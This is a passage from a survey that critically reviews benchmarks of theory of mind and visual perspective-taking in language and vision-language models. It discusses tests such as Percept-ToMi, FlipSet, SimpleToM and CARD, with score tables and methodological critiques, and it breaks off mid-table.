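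This is close to what Percept-ToMi tests, with a sleeper added. It is much harder than the children's test with two dolls and a box, so a low score does not mean that a model fails at something a four-year-old can do. To find the right pair of diggers, the model has to judge four people. If it judged each correctly 89% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all four right 63% of the time. The comparison is rough because the answer options can help a model that is unsure about one person. Still, GPT-5.1's 62% is compatible with the roughly 90% per sentence that the better models scored on Percept-ToMi.

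| Test | What the model must work out | How it answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percept-ToMi | Who was in the room for each sentence | Lists names sentence by sentence | Average 78% of sentences |
| Percept-FANToM | Who was in the conversation for each utterance | Lists names utterance by utterance | Average 93% of utterances |
| CogToM, pictures and table | What someone sees from another position | One letter | Median about 20% of questions |
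| CogToM, See-Know | Who was present and awake, and what they will do | One letter | 62% of questions for GPT-5.1 |

The batteries therefore contradict each other less than their main results suggest. When models knew the rule and could write down each judgement, they did well at tracking who was present, but they did badly when they had to convert one view of a table into another without writing out their working. Whether perception appears easier or harder for models than belief depends largely on which of these tasks is used to measure it.

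GPT-5.1's high score on hidden emotions should also be treated with some caution, because the model generated scenes and draft answers for most of the battery. The two annotators agreed 86% of the time on the hidden-emotion drafts, and another reviewer found defects in 8%. The team revised or discarded flawed questions, but GPT-5.1 may still have had an advantage on material it helped write. If this advantage was greater for hidden emotions than for See-Know, it would exaggerate the gap between the two scores.

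### Stating what a character does not know

Jeon and Lee (2026), in *PICTURE*, looked for another way to reduce false-belief errors. They first edited the Percept-ToMi stories by adding "[character] does not know that" before every event the character had missed. In the story about the boots, this would give "Lucas does not know that Ella moved the boots to the pantry." The models did substantially better on false-belief questions and no worse on true-belief ones.

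The list of perceivers raised the average false-belief score by only two points. This suggests that the models often failed to infer Lucas's ignorance from his absence from the list, as a reader who understands that seeing leads to knowing could. Pi and colleagues found a similar gap with transparent containers, where GPT-4 improved most when the story said that Anna recognised what was inside.

The comparison is flawed because the list was in a structured format and the added words were ordinary prose. Adding "Lucas did not see that" to the stories would test whether the statement about knowledge made the difference. Even the improved scores would not show that a model had worked out what Lucas believes, because the access rule is enough to answer correctly when there are only two containers.

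In August 2026, Jeon and Lee published a prompting method based on their finding, also called PICTURE. It keeps the whole story, asks the model which events the character does and does not know about, and then tells it to think step by step. They compared it with other prompts on ToMi, FANToM and BigToM. BigToM's stories are more natural, and some say outright that a character did not notice a change. The table gives GPT-4o's scores on false-belief questions.

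| Method | BigToM | ToMi | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 88.6% | 80.2% | 52.5% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.2% | 83.3% | 76.8% |
| PercepToM | 87.5% | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| PICTURE | 96.5% | 90.5% | 91.5% |

Across four models and three tests, PICTURE beat the best competing method by an average of 7.3 percentage points on false-belief questions. On three newer models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, the average gain was about 5.5 points. The study did not test any of the leading models of 2026, which may benefit less from the method.

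The FANToM column also shows how much the scoring matters. GPT-4o got 52.5% when Jeon and Lee scored belief questions one at a time, but its score for complete sets in the 2024 study was 2%. The content of the questions makes the gain from PICTURE on this test less surprising. In one conversation, Richard leaves to receive a delivery, and Elena then describes her biggest challenge as a parent. The model must decide whether Richard believes the challenge was the one she described or is unaware of it. He is unaware of it, so he has no mistaken belief to identify, and a model that has just listed what he doesn't know has little left to work out.

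On BigToM, most of GPT-4o's gain came from questions about what a character will do. In false-belief stories, its accuracy on these questions rose from 79.5% to 94.1%, while its accuracy on questions about what the character believes rose only from 97.8% to 98.8%. Without help, GPT-4o could usually say what the character believed but was less reliable at predicting the character's action. Writing out what the character did not know seems to have helped GPT-4o use that information.

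Jeon and Lee also varied the instruction for GPT-3.5 on ToMi. Six ways of asking what the character knows gave false-belief scores between 82.3% and 83.5%. When told to "completely ignore" what the character thinks, the model still scored 76.7%, compared with about 57% when the extra sentence was about the weather or a restaurant. Much of the improvement therefore came from mentioning the character's thoughts, even in an instruction to ignore them.

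Like the earlier team, Jeon and Lee describe the problem as poor inhibition. But they define inhibition as answering correctly even though the prompt contains events the character doesn't know about. By that definition, any method that raises false-belief scores on complete stories improves inhibition, so the higher scores cannot show that poor inhibition caused the errors.

Jeon and Lee's error analysis suggests that mistakes can arise when the model works out the character's perspective, before it answers the question. They examined GPT-3.5's answers to 50 false-belief questions from ToMi. With SimToM, another method that removes events the character missed, the model treated unknown events as known in 18% of the questions and known events as unknown in 30%. With PICTURE, these rates fell to 2% and 6%. They also examined 50 questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong with PICTURE, and found that it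 had described the character's perspective incorrectly in 80% of them. In one, Emma leaves the lounge after Alexander moves some peas there, but the model wrote that she had left before the move.

That is a mistake about who was present, which models were supposed to be good at judging. GPT-3.5 was one of the two weakest models on the perception part of Percept-ToMi, so its errors may not be typical. GPT-4o got more than 90% of those sentences right but still missed 14% of the false-belief questions when it had the correct perceivers. Its remaining errors must have come from a later step, such as inferring what the character knew or using that knowledge to answer the question.

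## Image tests of what another viewer sees

An image gives a model its own view of a scene, so image tests can detect egocentric errors, in which the model answers from its own view instead of the other viewer's, as with the digit on Nora's card. Most written stories can't detect this error because they don't give the model a view of its own.

Researchers began running such tests in 2024, when Góral, Ziarko and colleagues gave models a Level 1 test from experiments with adults in *Seeing Through Their Eyes*. *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (Prunty, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and older models did poorly on this kind of test, particularly on questions about position. Leonard, Woodard and Murray (2024) showed GPT-4o a figure facing in different directions. The model was almost always wrong when the figure's view differed from its own, and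 asking it to reason step by step helped only when the two views were exactly opposite. They tested only one model, with as few as eight trials per condition.

*The 3D-PC* (Linsley, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared people with a large collection of neural networks that process images. The networks were very accurate at judging which objects were nearer, but scored close to chance on a basic perspective-taking task that people found easy. Training on that task raised the networks almost to human level. On a second version, designed to defeat visual shortcuts, the trained networks fell back to chance, but people did not. A model can therefore learn to pass one perspective-taking test without learning to work out what another viewer sees.

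### A figure that can face any direction

Prunty and colleagues gave four OpenAI models the Rotating Figure Task, which comes from a 2013 study of adults by Surtees, Apperly and Samson. The models were GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. All four could use a separate tool to write out their reasoning before they submitted an answer, which models could not do on CogToM's question about the table.

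Each image shows a room from above, with a person in the middle and a number or letter on the floor. The symbols include pairs such as 6 and 9, or p and d, that become each other when turned upside down. At an angle of 0°, the person sees the symbol the same way up as the viewer does, and at 180° the person sees it upside down. The researchers varied the angle over the full circle and asked each model 27,000 questions about 15,000 images.

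Two control conditions tested whether the models could read the images. In the first, all four models named an upright symbol correctly 82% to 91% of the time. In the second, they had to name the colour of the wall directly in front of the person. The researchers had added an arrow to show the person's line of sight because models in pilot tests had struggled to tell which way the person faced. Even with the arrow, scores ranged from 40% for GPT-4o-mini to 72% for o3, where guessing would give 25%. Excluding images in which the person faced a corner raised the range to 44% to 80%.

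Prunty and colleagues call performance on the controls strong, but that overstates it. If o3 misjudges the wall one time in five, some of its errors on the main questions probably also come from misreading which way the person is facing.

For Level 1, the models had to say whether the person could see the symbol. Nothing in the room blocked the view, so the answer depended only on whether the symbol was in front of or behind the person. For Level 2, the symbol was always in front of the person, slightly to one side. The models had to say which number or letter the person saw or, in a separate question, whether it was on the person's left or right.

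| Question | Model | 0–45° | 45–90° | 90–135° | 135–180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: can the person see it? | GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 60% | 68% | 74% |
| | GPT-4o | 70% | 67% | 74% | 78% |
| | o4-mini | 99% | 81% | 83% | 98% |
| | o3 | 77% | 79% | 77% | 75% |
| Level 2: what does the person see? | GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 51% | 21% | 7% |
| | GPT-4o | 31% | 28% | 34% | 54% |
| | o4-mini | 45% | 28% | 32% | 57% |
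| | o3 | 60% | 37% | 33% | 72% |
| Level 2: is it on the person's left or right? | GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 53% | 43% | 25% |
| | GPT-4o | 78% | 59% | 44% | 19% |
| | o4-mini | 86% | 67% | 63% | 80% |
| | o3 | 61% | 56% | 50% | 66% |

All four models did better overall when asked whether the person could see the symbol (Level 1) than when asked what the person saw. Children also find Level 1 easier.

GPT-4o-mini's answers about the symbol's appearance show the egocentric error most clearly. Its accuracy fell from 82% when the person's view was close to its own to 7% when the views were nearly opposite. Guessing between the two readings of the symbol would be right about half the time at every angle, so the model must have been giving a particular wrong answer, most likely the symbol as it appears in the image.

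The two reasoning models did best near 0° and 180° and worst in between. Prunty and colleagues suggest that when the person is on the opposite side, these models use a mirroring rule that turns a 6 into a 9 and left into right. The rule does not help at 90°, where the symbol lies on its side in the image and the person's left is the viewer's up or down.

In the table, only o3 clearly adjusted its answer to the person's direction. A model that ignores this direction might report the symbol as it looks in the image with probability *q*. It would then be right with probability *q* at 0° and at most 1 − *q* at 180°, so its two scores could not add up to more than 100%. For the question about what the person sees, the 0° and 180° scores add up to 89% for GPT-4o-mini, 85% for GPT-4o, 102% for o4-mini and 132% for o3.

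For left and right, the totals are 97% for both GPT models, 127% for o3 and 166% for o4-mini. So o4-mini could often reverse left and right for a person facing the other way, but there is little evidence that it could do the same for a 6 and a 9. Even the high totals don't prove that a model followed the arrow, because the symbol always lay in front of the person in these images. A model could therefore infer the direction from whether the symbol was above or below the person.

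GPT-4o's 31% near 0° is odd, because at that angle a model can answer correctly by reading the symbol off the image. GPT-4o was capable of this, since it got 75% right near 0° in a harder condition, where there was a symbol on each side of the person and the question was what the person saw on a given side. With a single symbol, it may have turned the 6 into a 9 unnecessarily. The instructions may have encouraged this, since they included a direction to pay attention to whether a number appears as a 6 or a 9 from different angles. If so, GPT-4o allowed for the possibility that another person sees something different without checking whether that was true in this case.

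In the two-symbol condition, a model must work out which symbol is on the person's left or right and how that symbol looks to the person. Guessing would give 25%. Near 180°, both GPT models scored 2%, as one would expect if they chose the wrong symbol and read it from their own side. The reasoning models scored 28% and 31%, close to chance, so the mirroring rule was not enough for them to do both steps together.

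Adults, by contrast, are highly accurate on the original task, and on Level 2 questions they take longer as the angle between the two views grows. Leonard and Murray (2026), in *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models*, note that the angle makes little difference to response times on Level 1 questions. These results suggest that people answer Level 2 questions by mentally turning the scene, or imagining themselves moving, through the whole angle. If o3 did something similar and made more mistakes the further it had to turn, its accuracy should have been lowest near 180°, but it was highest there.

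The comparison is indirect because it uses response times for people and accuracy for models. The length of a reasoning model's written working would be more comparable to response time, and if it increased with angle, that would be some evidence of a gradual process. Prunty and colleagues did not report this length.

### A director who cannot see every object

In the Director Task, a "director" gives instructions about objects on a set of shelves but cannot see all of the objects. Prunty and colleagues told the models that the director stands on the far side of a grid of 16 compartments, some with opaque backs. If the director asks for the smallest star and the smallest one is hidden from him, the model should choose the smallest star he can see. The team generated 8,000 grids and presented each as both an image and text.

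Some instructions used "leftmost" or "rightmost". The director said whether he meant these words from his own side, which reverses them, or from the model's side, so a model that always swapped left and right would fail half of these trials. The table gives accuracy on instructions from the director's side, averaged over images and text. The first two columns exclude instructions with "leftmost" or "rightmost". The last column includes only those instructions, in trials where no matching object was hidden.

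| Model | No hidden object matches | A hidden object also matches | "Leftmost" or "rightmost" from the director's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 74% | 20% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 20% | 29% |
| o4-mini | 93% | 50% | 19% |
| o3 | 98% | 59% | 97% |

The best model still erred on about 40% of the trials in which a hidden object also fitted the description. Prunty and colleagues also report a larger fall in accuracy for o3, from 97% to 37%. That comparison covers only instructions about position, and half of its trials use "leftmost" or "rightmost", which are much harder when an object is also hidden. Their published coefficients imply that o3 was right only about 25% of the time when it had to both account for a hidden object and reverse left and right. Since o3 could reverse left and right almost perfectly when nothing relevant was hidden, its difficulty came from the hidden object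 or from combining the two tasks.

Prunty and colleagues count the hidden-object trials as Level 2 because the model has to suppress its own knowledge of what is in the blocked compartments. But all the model needs to know about the director's view is whether he can see a given object, which is a Level 1 judgement. The difficulty is in using that judgement to choose an object, and the model is never asked directly for the judgement itself.

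The text version of the grid lists the objects and their sizes in words and marks every compartment hidden from the director as blocked. When no hidden object matched, accuracy across the four models was 95% with text and 74% with images. When a hidden object also matched, accuracy fell to 42% with text and 29% with images. Trouble reading images therefore cannot explain most of the failure, because accuracy also fell when the text stated which compartments the director couldn't see into.

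A model could still fail the text version of the Director Task because it has a more general difficulty with searching a grid under several conditions. To find the smallest star, it has to find all the stars, discard the hidden ones, compare the rest and give the right coordinates. A useful control would mark some compartments as locked instead of blocked from view, and tell the model not to choose from those. The search would be the same, but the reason for ignoring an object would be unrelated to what anyone sees. The false-photograph test is a similar control for the Sally-Anne test.

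The models also reversed left and right unevenly across the two tasks. On the Rotating Figure Task, o4-mini correctly answered 80% of the questions about left and right when the person faced almost the opposite way. In the Director Task, it was correct 19% of the time when the director said "leftmost" from his own side. In most of its mistakes, it chose a compartment too far towards the other side, as if it had taken left to mean its own left. It was correct 95% of the time when the director used the model's left and right, so it could follow the instruction. It usually reversed left and right when asked about them directly, but often failed to when it had to do so as a step in choosing an object.

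People also make mistakes on this task, and Keysar, Lin and Barr used it in 2003 to study the limits of adults' use of theory of mind. Prunty and colleagues did not test people on their grids, so it isn't known how many of the hidden objects people would have chosen by mistake.

### A card and a toy monkey

*Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave a simpler Level 2 test, FlipSet, to a larger set of 103 publicly available models. Each photograph shows a toy monkey on the far side of a card printed with letters or digits, and the question is what the monkey sees on the card. The test uses 28 strings, from a single letter to combinations of four letters and digits, each with 12 arrangements of the answer options.

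If the card reads "81", the four options are "18", "81", "78" and "87". Wang and colleagues count "18" as correct because "81" looks like "18" when rotated 180°. "81" is the egocentric answer, "78" is a visually similar distractor, and "87" is an unrelated choice. A fifth category covers blank and unusable answers. Each wrong option has a different likely cause, so the test can show both how and how often a model goes wrong.

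| Type of answer | Share of all answers |
|---|---|
| Correct | 9.0% |
| Egocentric | 75.9% |
| Visually similar | 8.3% |
| Unrelated | 5.3% |
| Unusable | 1.6% |

The average score was 8.96%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The best model scored 33.9%. Wang and colleagues sometimes describe the figure for egocentric answers as a share of errors, but it is a share of all answers. About 83% of the errors were egocentric.

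A minor part of this bias may come from the order of the options. Wang and colleagues write that each type of answer appears equally often in each position, but in the 12 arrangements they print, the egocentric answer is option A six times and never option D. A model that always chose A would give 25% correct and 50% egocentric answers. Falcon and OmniLMM have exactly those scores. But position cannot account for an average of 76%, so most models must have favoured the string in the photograph.

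A more serious problem is that the keyed answers turn the string through 180°, which doesn't fit the scene Wang and colleagues describe. The card stands upright, with the camera facing its front and the monkey facing its back, so the monkey would see no string at all. If the card were transparent, the monkey would see a mirror image, in which a "d" looks like a "b", but the key gives "p". The keyed answers would be right if the card lay flat on the floor between the camera and the monkey, as Nora's card lies on the table.

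In one printed example, the card reads "q", and the model DeepSeek-VL predicts that the letter will look like a "p" from the opposite side. This is the correct mirror image, but it counts as an error because the answer key gives "b". Few models can have lost many points this way, since only 8.3% of answers fell into the visually similar category. The lack of a correct option is a bigger concern. A respondent who noticed that the monkey was looking at the back of the card would have to guess what the question meant. If they assumed that both sides carried the same string, "81" would be a reasonable answer.

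FlipSet therefore shows that these models tend to repeat the string in the photograph. It is weaker evidence that they cannot work out how things look to someone else, because the scene, as described, does not support the answer scored as correct. Photographs of a card lying flat would fix this, and testing people on the same photographs would show how people understand the scene.

### Whether the models have the parts and cannot combine them

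Wang and colleagues argue that models have the separate abilities needed for Level 2 perspective-taking but cannot combine them. They gave 24 models two further questions about the same photographs. The first was a yes-or-no question about whether the monkey was seeing a different string from the one in the image. The second was about what the string would be if someone rotated it by 180°. It did not mention the monkey and had the same four options as the main question.

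Wang and colleagues call the yes-or-no question "ToM", for theory of mind, and models averaged 90.4% on it. They say the name is a simplification and describe the question as a simple visibility judgement. It is closest to Level 1 perspective-taking and is not about what the monkey knows or believes. The monkey has no false belief, because nothing in the scene has changed. A high "ToM" score with a low Level 2 score is therefore not the reverse of the pattern in autistic children, although the labels make it look that way.

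A model can also easily pass this question without considering the monkey, because the right answer is always "yes." Answering "yes" every time would score 100%, as 13 of the 24 models did. Reed and Peterson's knowledge questions had a similar flaw, except that the right answer was always "no." Adding photographs in which the monkey sits next to the camera would make "no" the right answer on some trials.

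On the rotation question, the 24 models averaged 26.1%, compared with 25% for guessing. If models that don't know the answer guess evenly among the four options, this average means they knew the answer only about 1.5% of the time. On average, then, the models had almost no ability to rotate strings, so they had little such ability to combine with anything else. Individual models differed widely, as a selection of the stronger ones shows.

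| Model | "ToM" question | Rotation question | What does the monkey see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 15% | 41% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 86% | 54% | 7% |
| InternVL2.5 26B | 100% | 44% | 17% |
| InternVL2.5 38B | 83% | 51% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 100% | 51% | 34% |
| Average of all 24 | 90% | 26% | 10% |

Wang and colleagues write that 16 of the 24 models scored above chance on rotation but at or below chance on Level 2. In their figure, however, only 11 models exceeded 25% on rotation, and nine of those stayed at or below 25% on Level 2. The other 13 showed no evidence that they could rotate a string, so their results can't show whether models fail to combine abilities they have. Several of the 13 scored below 10% on rotation, probably because they repeated the printed string there too. If so, their apparent egocentric errors about the monkey may come from a tendency to copy text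 from images that also appears when no other viewer is involved.

Wang and colleagues also predicted each model's Level 2 score from its performance on the two control questions, and found that 22 of the 24 models scored below the prediction. Multiplying the two control scores gives the same count. This method ignores guessing. A model that guessed every answer would get 50% on the yes-or-no question and 25% on rotation, so its predicted Level 2 score would be 12.5%, although guessing would give 25%. The mistake makes the predictions too low for weak models, so it did not create the shortfall, but the size of the shortfall has no clear meaning as a result.

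The best evidence for the claim comes from the 11 models that could rotate strings to some extent. All of them did worse on the question about the monkey, even though the photographs and answer options were the same. Gemma 3 27B fell from 54% to 7%. These models may be unable to apply rotation to another viewer's position, as Wang and colleagues believe. But the rotation question specifies how to change the string, whereas in the monkey question the model has to work out which change is needed, and rotation is the wrong one if the card is upright. Reasonable doubt about the scene would therefore produce the same drop as a failure to combine two abilities.

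The correlations between the tasks are inconclusive. Rotation scores correlated strongly with Level 2 scores (*r* = 0.75), so weak rotation probably contributes to low Level 2 scores. But the two tasks use the same strings and options, so a tendency to copy the printed string would lower both scores and produce a correlation on its own. Scores on the "ToM" question did not correlate with Level 2 scores (*r* = 0.01), but more than half of the models scored exactly 100% on that question, so the scores varied too little to show much correlation with anything.

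### Newer tests and a model trained for the task

The models in these tests are old by the standards of late 2026, so their error rates are not a guide to those of the strongest current systems. Prunty and colleagues used versions of the four OpenAI models dated between July 2024 and April 2025, and the models in FlipSet's control experiment belong to families such as Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL.

*SpinBench* (Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues, April 2026) found the same kind of error, a strong egocentric bias, in a wider range of tasks. It tested 43 models on perspective-taking and on simpler skills that perspective-taking draws on, such as recognising an object from another side and judging relative positions. People answered 91.2% of the questions correctly. The models' accuracy on a task correlated strongly with how long people took on it. People and models therefore seem to find many of the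 same things difficult, unlike on the Rotating Figure Task, where the angles hardest for the reasoning models were not the hardest for people.

Leonard and Murray tried to remove the egocentric bias by training LLaVA-1.5-13B, a fairly small open model. In their main test, the model was right on every image in which the person faced the same way as the viewer and wrong on every image in which the person faced the opposite way. They added tokens to the model's vocabulary that record which way a person or object faces, and trained versions of the model to produce them. One kind of token describes the position of a person's shoulders and hips, and the other gives the location and orientation of objects. On the images that the original model always got wrong, the trained versions scored between 80% and 100%.

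Most of this gain may not have required the special tokens. Leonard and Murray also trained versions that received the same information in ordinary words, and these scored 80% to 85% on the same images. The scores move in steps of ten percentage points, which suggests there were only about ten such images, so the methods could differ by only one or two answers. The original model's internal activity already varied with the person's orientation, so it seems to have had some information about which way the person faced without using it in its answers.

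Training also improved accuracy on other image sets, including photographs of real scenes, so the model did not just memorise the main test. On images of toy bricks, accuracy for people with a different view rose from 27% to between 66% and 86%, depending on the kind of token. But a model can answer many of these questions by deciding whether a person faces the same way or the opposite way and reversing left and right if necessary. Leonard and Murray use this rule to explain the object-based version's one reported failure on the main test. The person stood at 120°, fairly close to the point where left and right swap, and the model treated the two views as aligned. Researchers could test whether the model learned more than this rule by giving it Prunty and colleagues' questions about a 6 or a 9 seen from the side.

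## Tests in which a model must act on what another agent knows

A model can correctly state what a character knows and then fail to use that information. GPT-4o was better at saying what BigToM's characters believed than at predicting what they would do. In the Director Task, models often chose objects that the director could not see. Researchers have begun to test for this kind of failure by giving models a decision whose right answer depends on what someone else knows.

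### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) call the ability to predict another agent "literal theory of mind" and the ability to adapt to that agent "functional theory of mind". They argue that nobody should assume a language model that can predict an agent will use the prediction when deciding what to do. We usually make this assumption about people.

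Their main demonstration is Rock, Paper, Scissors, played for 100 rounds against an opponent that always makes the same move. A win earns one point, a tie nothing, and a loss costs a point. The researchers measured how well a model played by its regret per round:

regret = (best possible score − score obtained) / number of rounds.

Regret is 0 for a perfect player and about 1 for a player who chooses at random. The researchers also asked each model to predict the opponent's next move, and calculated the regret the model would have had if it had always played the move that beats its prediction.

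| Player | Predictions right | Regret if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program that learns from past rounds | 97% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 92% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, reasoning step by step | 34% | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 64% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

LLaMA-2 predicted 92% of the moves but played only slightly better than chance. The reasoning model in the last row played almost perfectly but predicted fewer than two thirds of the moves. Mixtral's predictions fell to chance when it had to reason first, so the size of the gap between prediction and play depends heavily on the prompt.

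The game shows that a model can predict an opponent's move without acting well on the prediction, but it provides little evidence about theory of mind in the usual sense. Nothing is hidden from the opponent, and a program that tallies past moves can predict the opponent's moves. Some of the models' errors also came from difficulty with the game itself. Even when told the opponent's next move, LLaMA-3 70B had a regret of 0.24, and instructing it to maximise its score only reduced this to 0.15.

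### Whether Mary will buy the mouldy crisps

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests for a similar gap using stories about everyday situations in which a character doesn't know something. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model must say whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, after being told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. The stories do not mention what anyone sees or notices, so the model must infer that Mary can't see into the closed can. Three people checked each of the 1,147 stories.

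| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 92% | 22% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 50% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 67% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 64% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 74% | 66% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 84% | 60% |

Guessing would give 50% on every question. Llama scored 22% on the second, so it usually chose what Mary would do if she knew about the mould, which is the text version of the egocentric error.

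The awareness scores are less impressive than they look because the right answer is always no, as it was for Reed and Peterson's questions about Sally. The stories are designed so that the character never knows the important fact. A tendency to answer no may explain why Llama-3.2-1B scored 92% while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62%. The same tendency would lower scores on the third question, where the right answer is always that the action was reasonable. Adding stories in which Mary does know about the mould would show whether a model has this tendency.

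The second question offers a choice between two actions instead of yes and no, so a tendency to answer "no" cannot explain the low scores on it. When the researchers reminded each model of the awareness question and its own answer, GPT-4o's score for predicting behaviour rose from 50% to 83% and Claude's from 67% to 97%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised them only to 63% and 77%. In one story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o's reasoning discussed the danger at length and concluded that her neighbour would call animal control, but did not address whether the neighbour knew about the snake.

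Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, repeated the test with three open models and also found that a reminder helped. Llama-3.1-8B's score for predicting behaviour rose from 29% to 63%. An answered example from a related story raised it to 66% but lowered the model's score for judging behaviour from 26% to 14%, so the example did not make the model better overall at using what a character knows. Saxena and colleagues report that this model scored 99% on awareness and 29% on behaviour, while Gu and colleagues report 88% and 39%. On another benchmark, which follows characters' mental states over time, a Qwen model did better at applying mental states than at identifying them.

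SimpleToM's three questions ask the model only to predict or judge what Mary does, not to act, so in Riemer and colleagues' terms they all test literal theory of mind. The results show that a model may not consider a character's ignorance unless prompted to. The brain-damaged patients KV and IM had a similar difficulty with beliefs that nobody asked them about.

### A lever, a gate and a limited view

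In *CARD*, Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling (2026) gave multimodal models a task in which one agent's best action depends on what it has seen. Three agents move on an 11-by-11 grid. Two each hold a lever that keeps a gate open, and the third, the traveller, must pass through both gates to reach a goal. A lever-holder should hold on until the traveller has crossed and then let go. Each agent can see at most five cells away.

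The model receives four to eight pictures from an episode and answers questions about one of the agents. Each of the 444 episodes comes in two layouts. In the "true-belief" layout, the lever is close enough to the gate for its holder to see a crossing, and in the "false-belief" layout it is too far away. Some are "counter" episodes, in which the expected event never happens, for example because the traveller stops three cells before the gate.

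For a lever-holder, the right answers are as follows.

| What happens | "Belief": did it see the traveller cross? | "Knowledge": can it tell whether the traveller crossed? | "Intention": should it release the lever? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The traveller crosses, in sight | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The traveller crosses, out of sight | No | No | No |
| The traveller stops, gate in sight | No | Yes | No |
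| The traveller stops, gate out of sight | No | No | No |

Majumdar and colleagues tested four open models with roughly four to eight billion parameters. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers about the first lever-holder.

| Question | Model | Crosses, in sight | Crosses, out of sight | Stops, gate in sight | Stops, gate out of sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Qwen2-VL | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
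| | Gemma-4 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| | LLaVA-NeXT | 100 | 0 | 57 | 52 |
| | InternVL2.5 | 84 | 0 | 95 | 100 |
| Knowledge | Qwen2-VL | 100 | 100 | 48 | 100 |
| | Gemma-4 | 100 | 100 | 59 | 100 |
| | LLaVA-NeXT | 89 | 51 | 48 | 52 |
| | InternVL2.5 | 99 | 89 | 0 | 93 |
| Intention | All four | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On the belief question, three of the models answered according to what happened. If the traveller crossed, they answered that the lever-holder had seen it, even when the gate was out of the lever-holder's sight. On the knowledge question, the same three models took into account whether the lever-holder could see the gate, at least when the traveller did cross. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that answers about belief depend on what happened, while answers about knowledge depend on what was observed.

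Although this split looks like the human dissociation, it is between two questions about access, one of which mentions seeing and the other knowing. The "belief" question asks what the lever-holder saw, and no question asks what the lever-holder thinks. The lever-holder may not have a false belief in the false-belief layout, because it missed the crossing and could be unsure whether the traveller is through.

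The wording of the questions may explain much of this result. A model asked whether an agent saw the traveller cross may check only that the traveller crossed. The word "know" seems to have prompted a check of both whether the traveller crossed and whether the agent could see it. InternVL2.5 answered that the lever-holder knew only when the traveller crossed in the lever-holder's view, which would be correct for the belief question. It probably took the knowledge question to mean knowing *that* the traveller had crossed, which is impossible if nobody did. So the model could combine the event with the agent's view, but it did so on the knowledge question instead of the belief question.

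The knowledge answers were also less consistent than the conclusion suggests. When the traveller stopped and the gate was in sight, the models were right between 0% and 59% of the time. The answer key may be partly responsible, because it defines a lever-holder's knowledge as being able to see the traveller. A traveller three cells short of the gate can be out of the lever-holder's sight even when the gate is visible. When asked about the traveller's own knowledge, the models mostly said that the traveller did not know, regardless of what it could see.

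The models never recommended releasing either lever. A model that always answers "hold" is right in three of the four situations in the table (75%), and in about 65% of episodes, without considering what the lever-holder saw. Majumdar and colleagues added the counter episodes to defeat such default answers, but "hold" is the right answer for lever-holders in all of them. Only the first row of the table of right answers tests whether a model will ever recommend releasing a lever.

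Holding may also be a sensible choice. In one of the researchers' longer prompts, the whole team fails if the gate closes too early, while holding the lever too long only causes a delay. A cautious model that did not know whether the traveller was through would hold, and so would a model that did not understand why anyone should release. The researchers tried 12 versions of the prompt, including the original. Some stated the costs, some explained how far the agents could see, and one gave the rule that an agent should release only if it can see that the traveller has crossed.

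To pass, a model had to be right more than half the time in both layouts for a lever-holder. Majumdar and colleagues write that no prompt achieved this, but in a figure caption they list five passes among 192 combinations, only one of them in the expected direction. With the costs stated as numbers, Gemma-4 scored 70% on the second lever-holder when the gate was in sight and 86% when it was not. Always holding would have scored about 33% and 100%, respectively. The researchers do not accept this result as use of belief, but it meets their standard for passing. It suggests that part of what Gemma-4 had been missing was information about what was at stake. Qwen2-VL's responses hardly changed under any prompt, and a larger Qwen model with 32 billion parameters showed the same bias towards holding.

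The researchers also altered the models' internal activity along a direction associated with the belief question. This changed many answers about belief and knowledge but hardly any about intention, so a failure to process the scene is probably not the whole problem.

### Ask, tell or pass

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) introduces a text game in which the model and its teammate B play against C and D. The story describes people entering and leaving a room and putting objects into a bag, a box and a basket. Someone outside the room does not know what happens inside. At the end of the story, the model learns which player will have to name the contents of one container. A right answer earns that player's team a point. Before that player answers, the model may ask another player what is in a container, tell another player what is in one, or pass. Asking or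 telling carries a penalty of half a point, and passing carries none.

Four tasks separate what the model must take into account. In each, always making the same choice gives a score of 50%.

| Task | When to pass | When to pay | Average of seven capable models | GPT-5.2-chat | Average with everyone's knowledge listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self Knowledge | The model is still in the room | It has left and others remain: ask B | 53% | 50% | 92% |
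| Teammate Knowledge | B is still in the room | B has left and the contents have changed: tell B | 89% | 98% | 98% |
| True vs False Belief | B has left but is right about the contents | B has left and is wrong: tell B | 64% | 98% | 97% |
| Teammate vs Opponent | Help would go to an opponent | B needs help or can give it | 61% | 78% | 77% |

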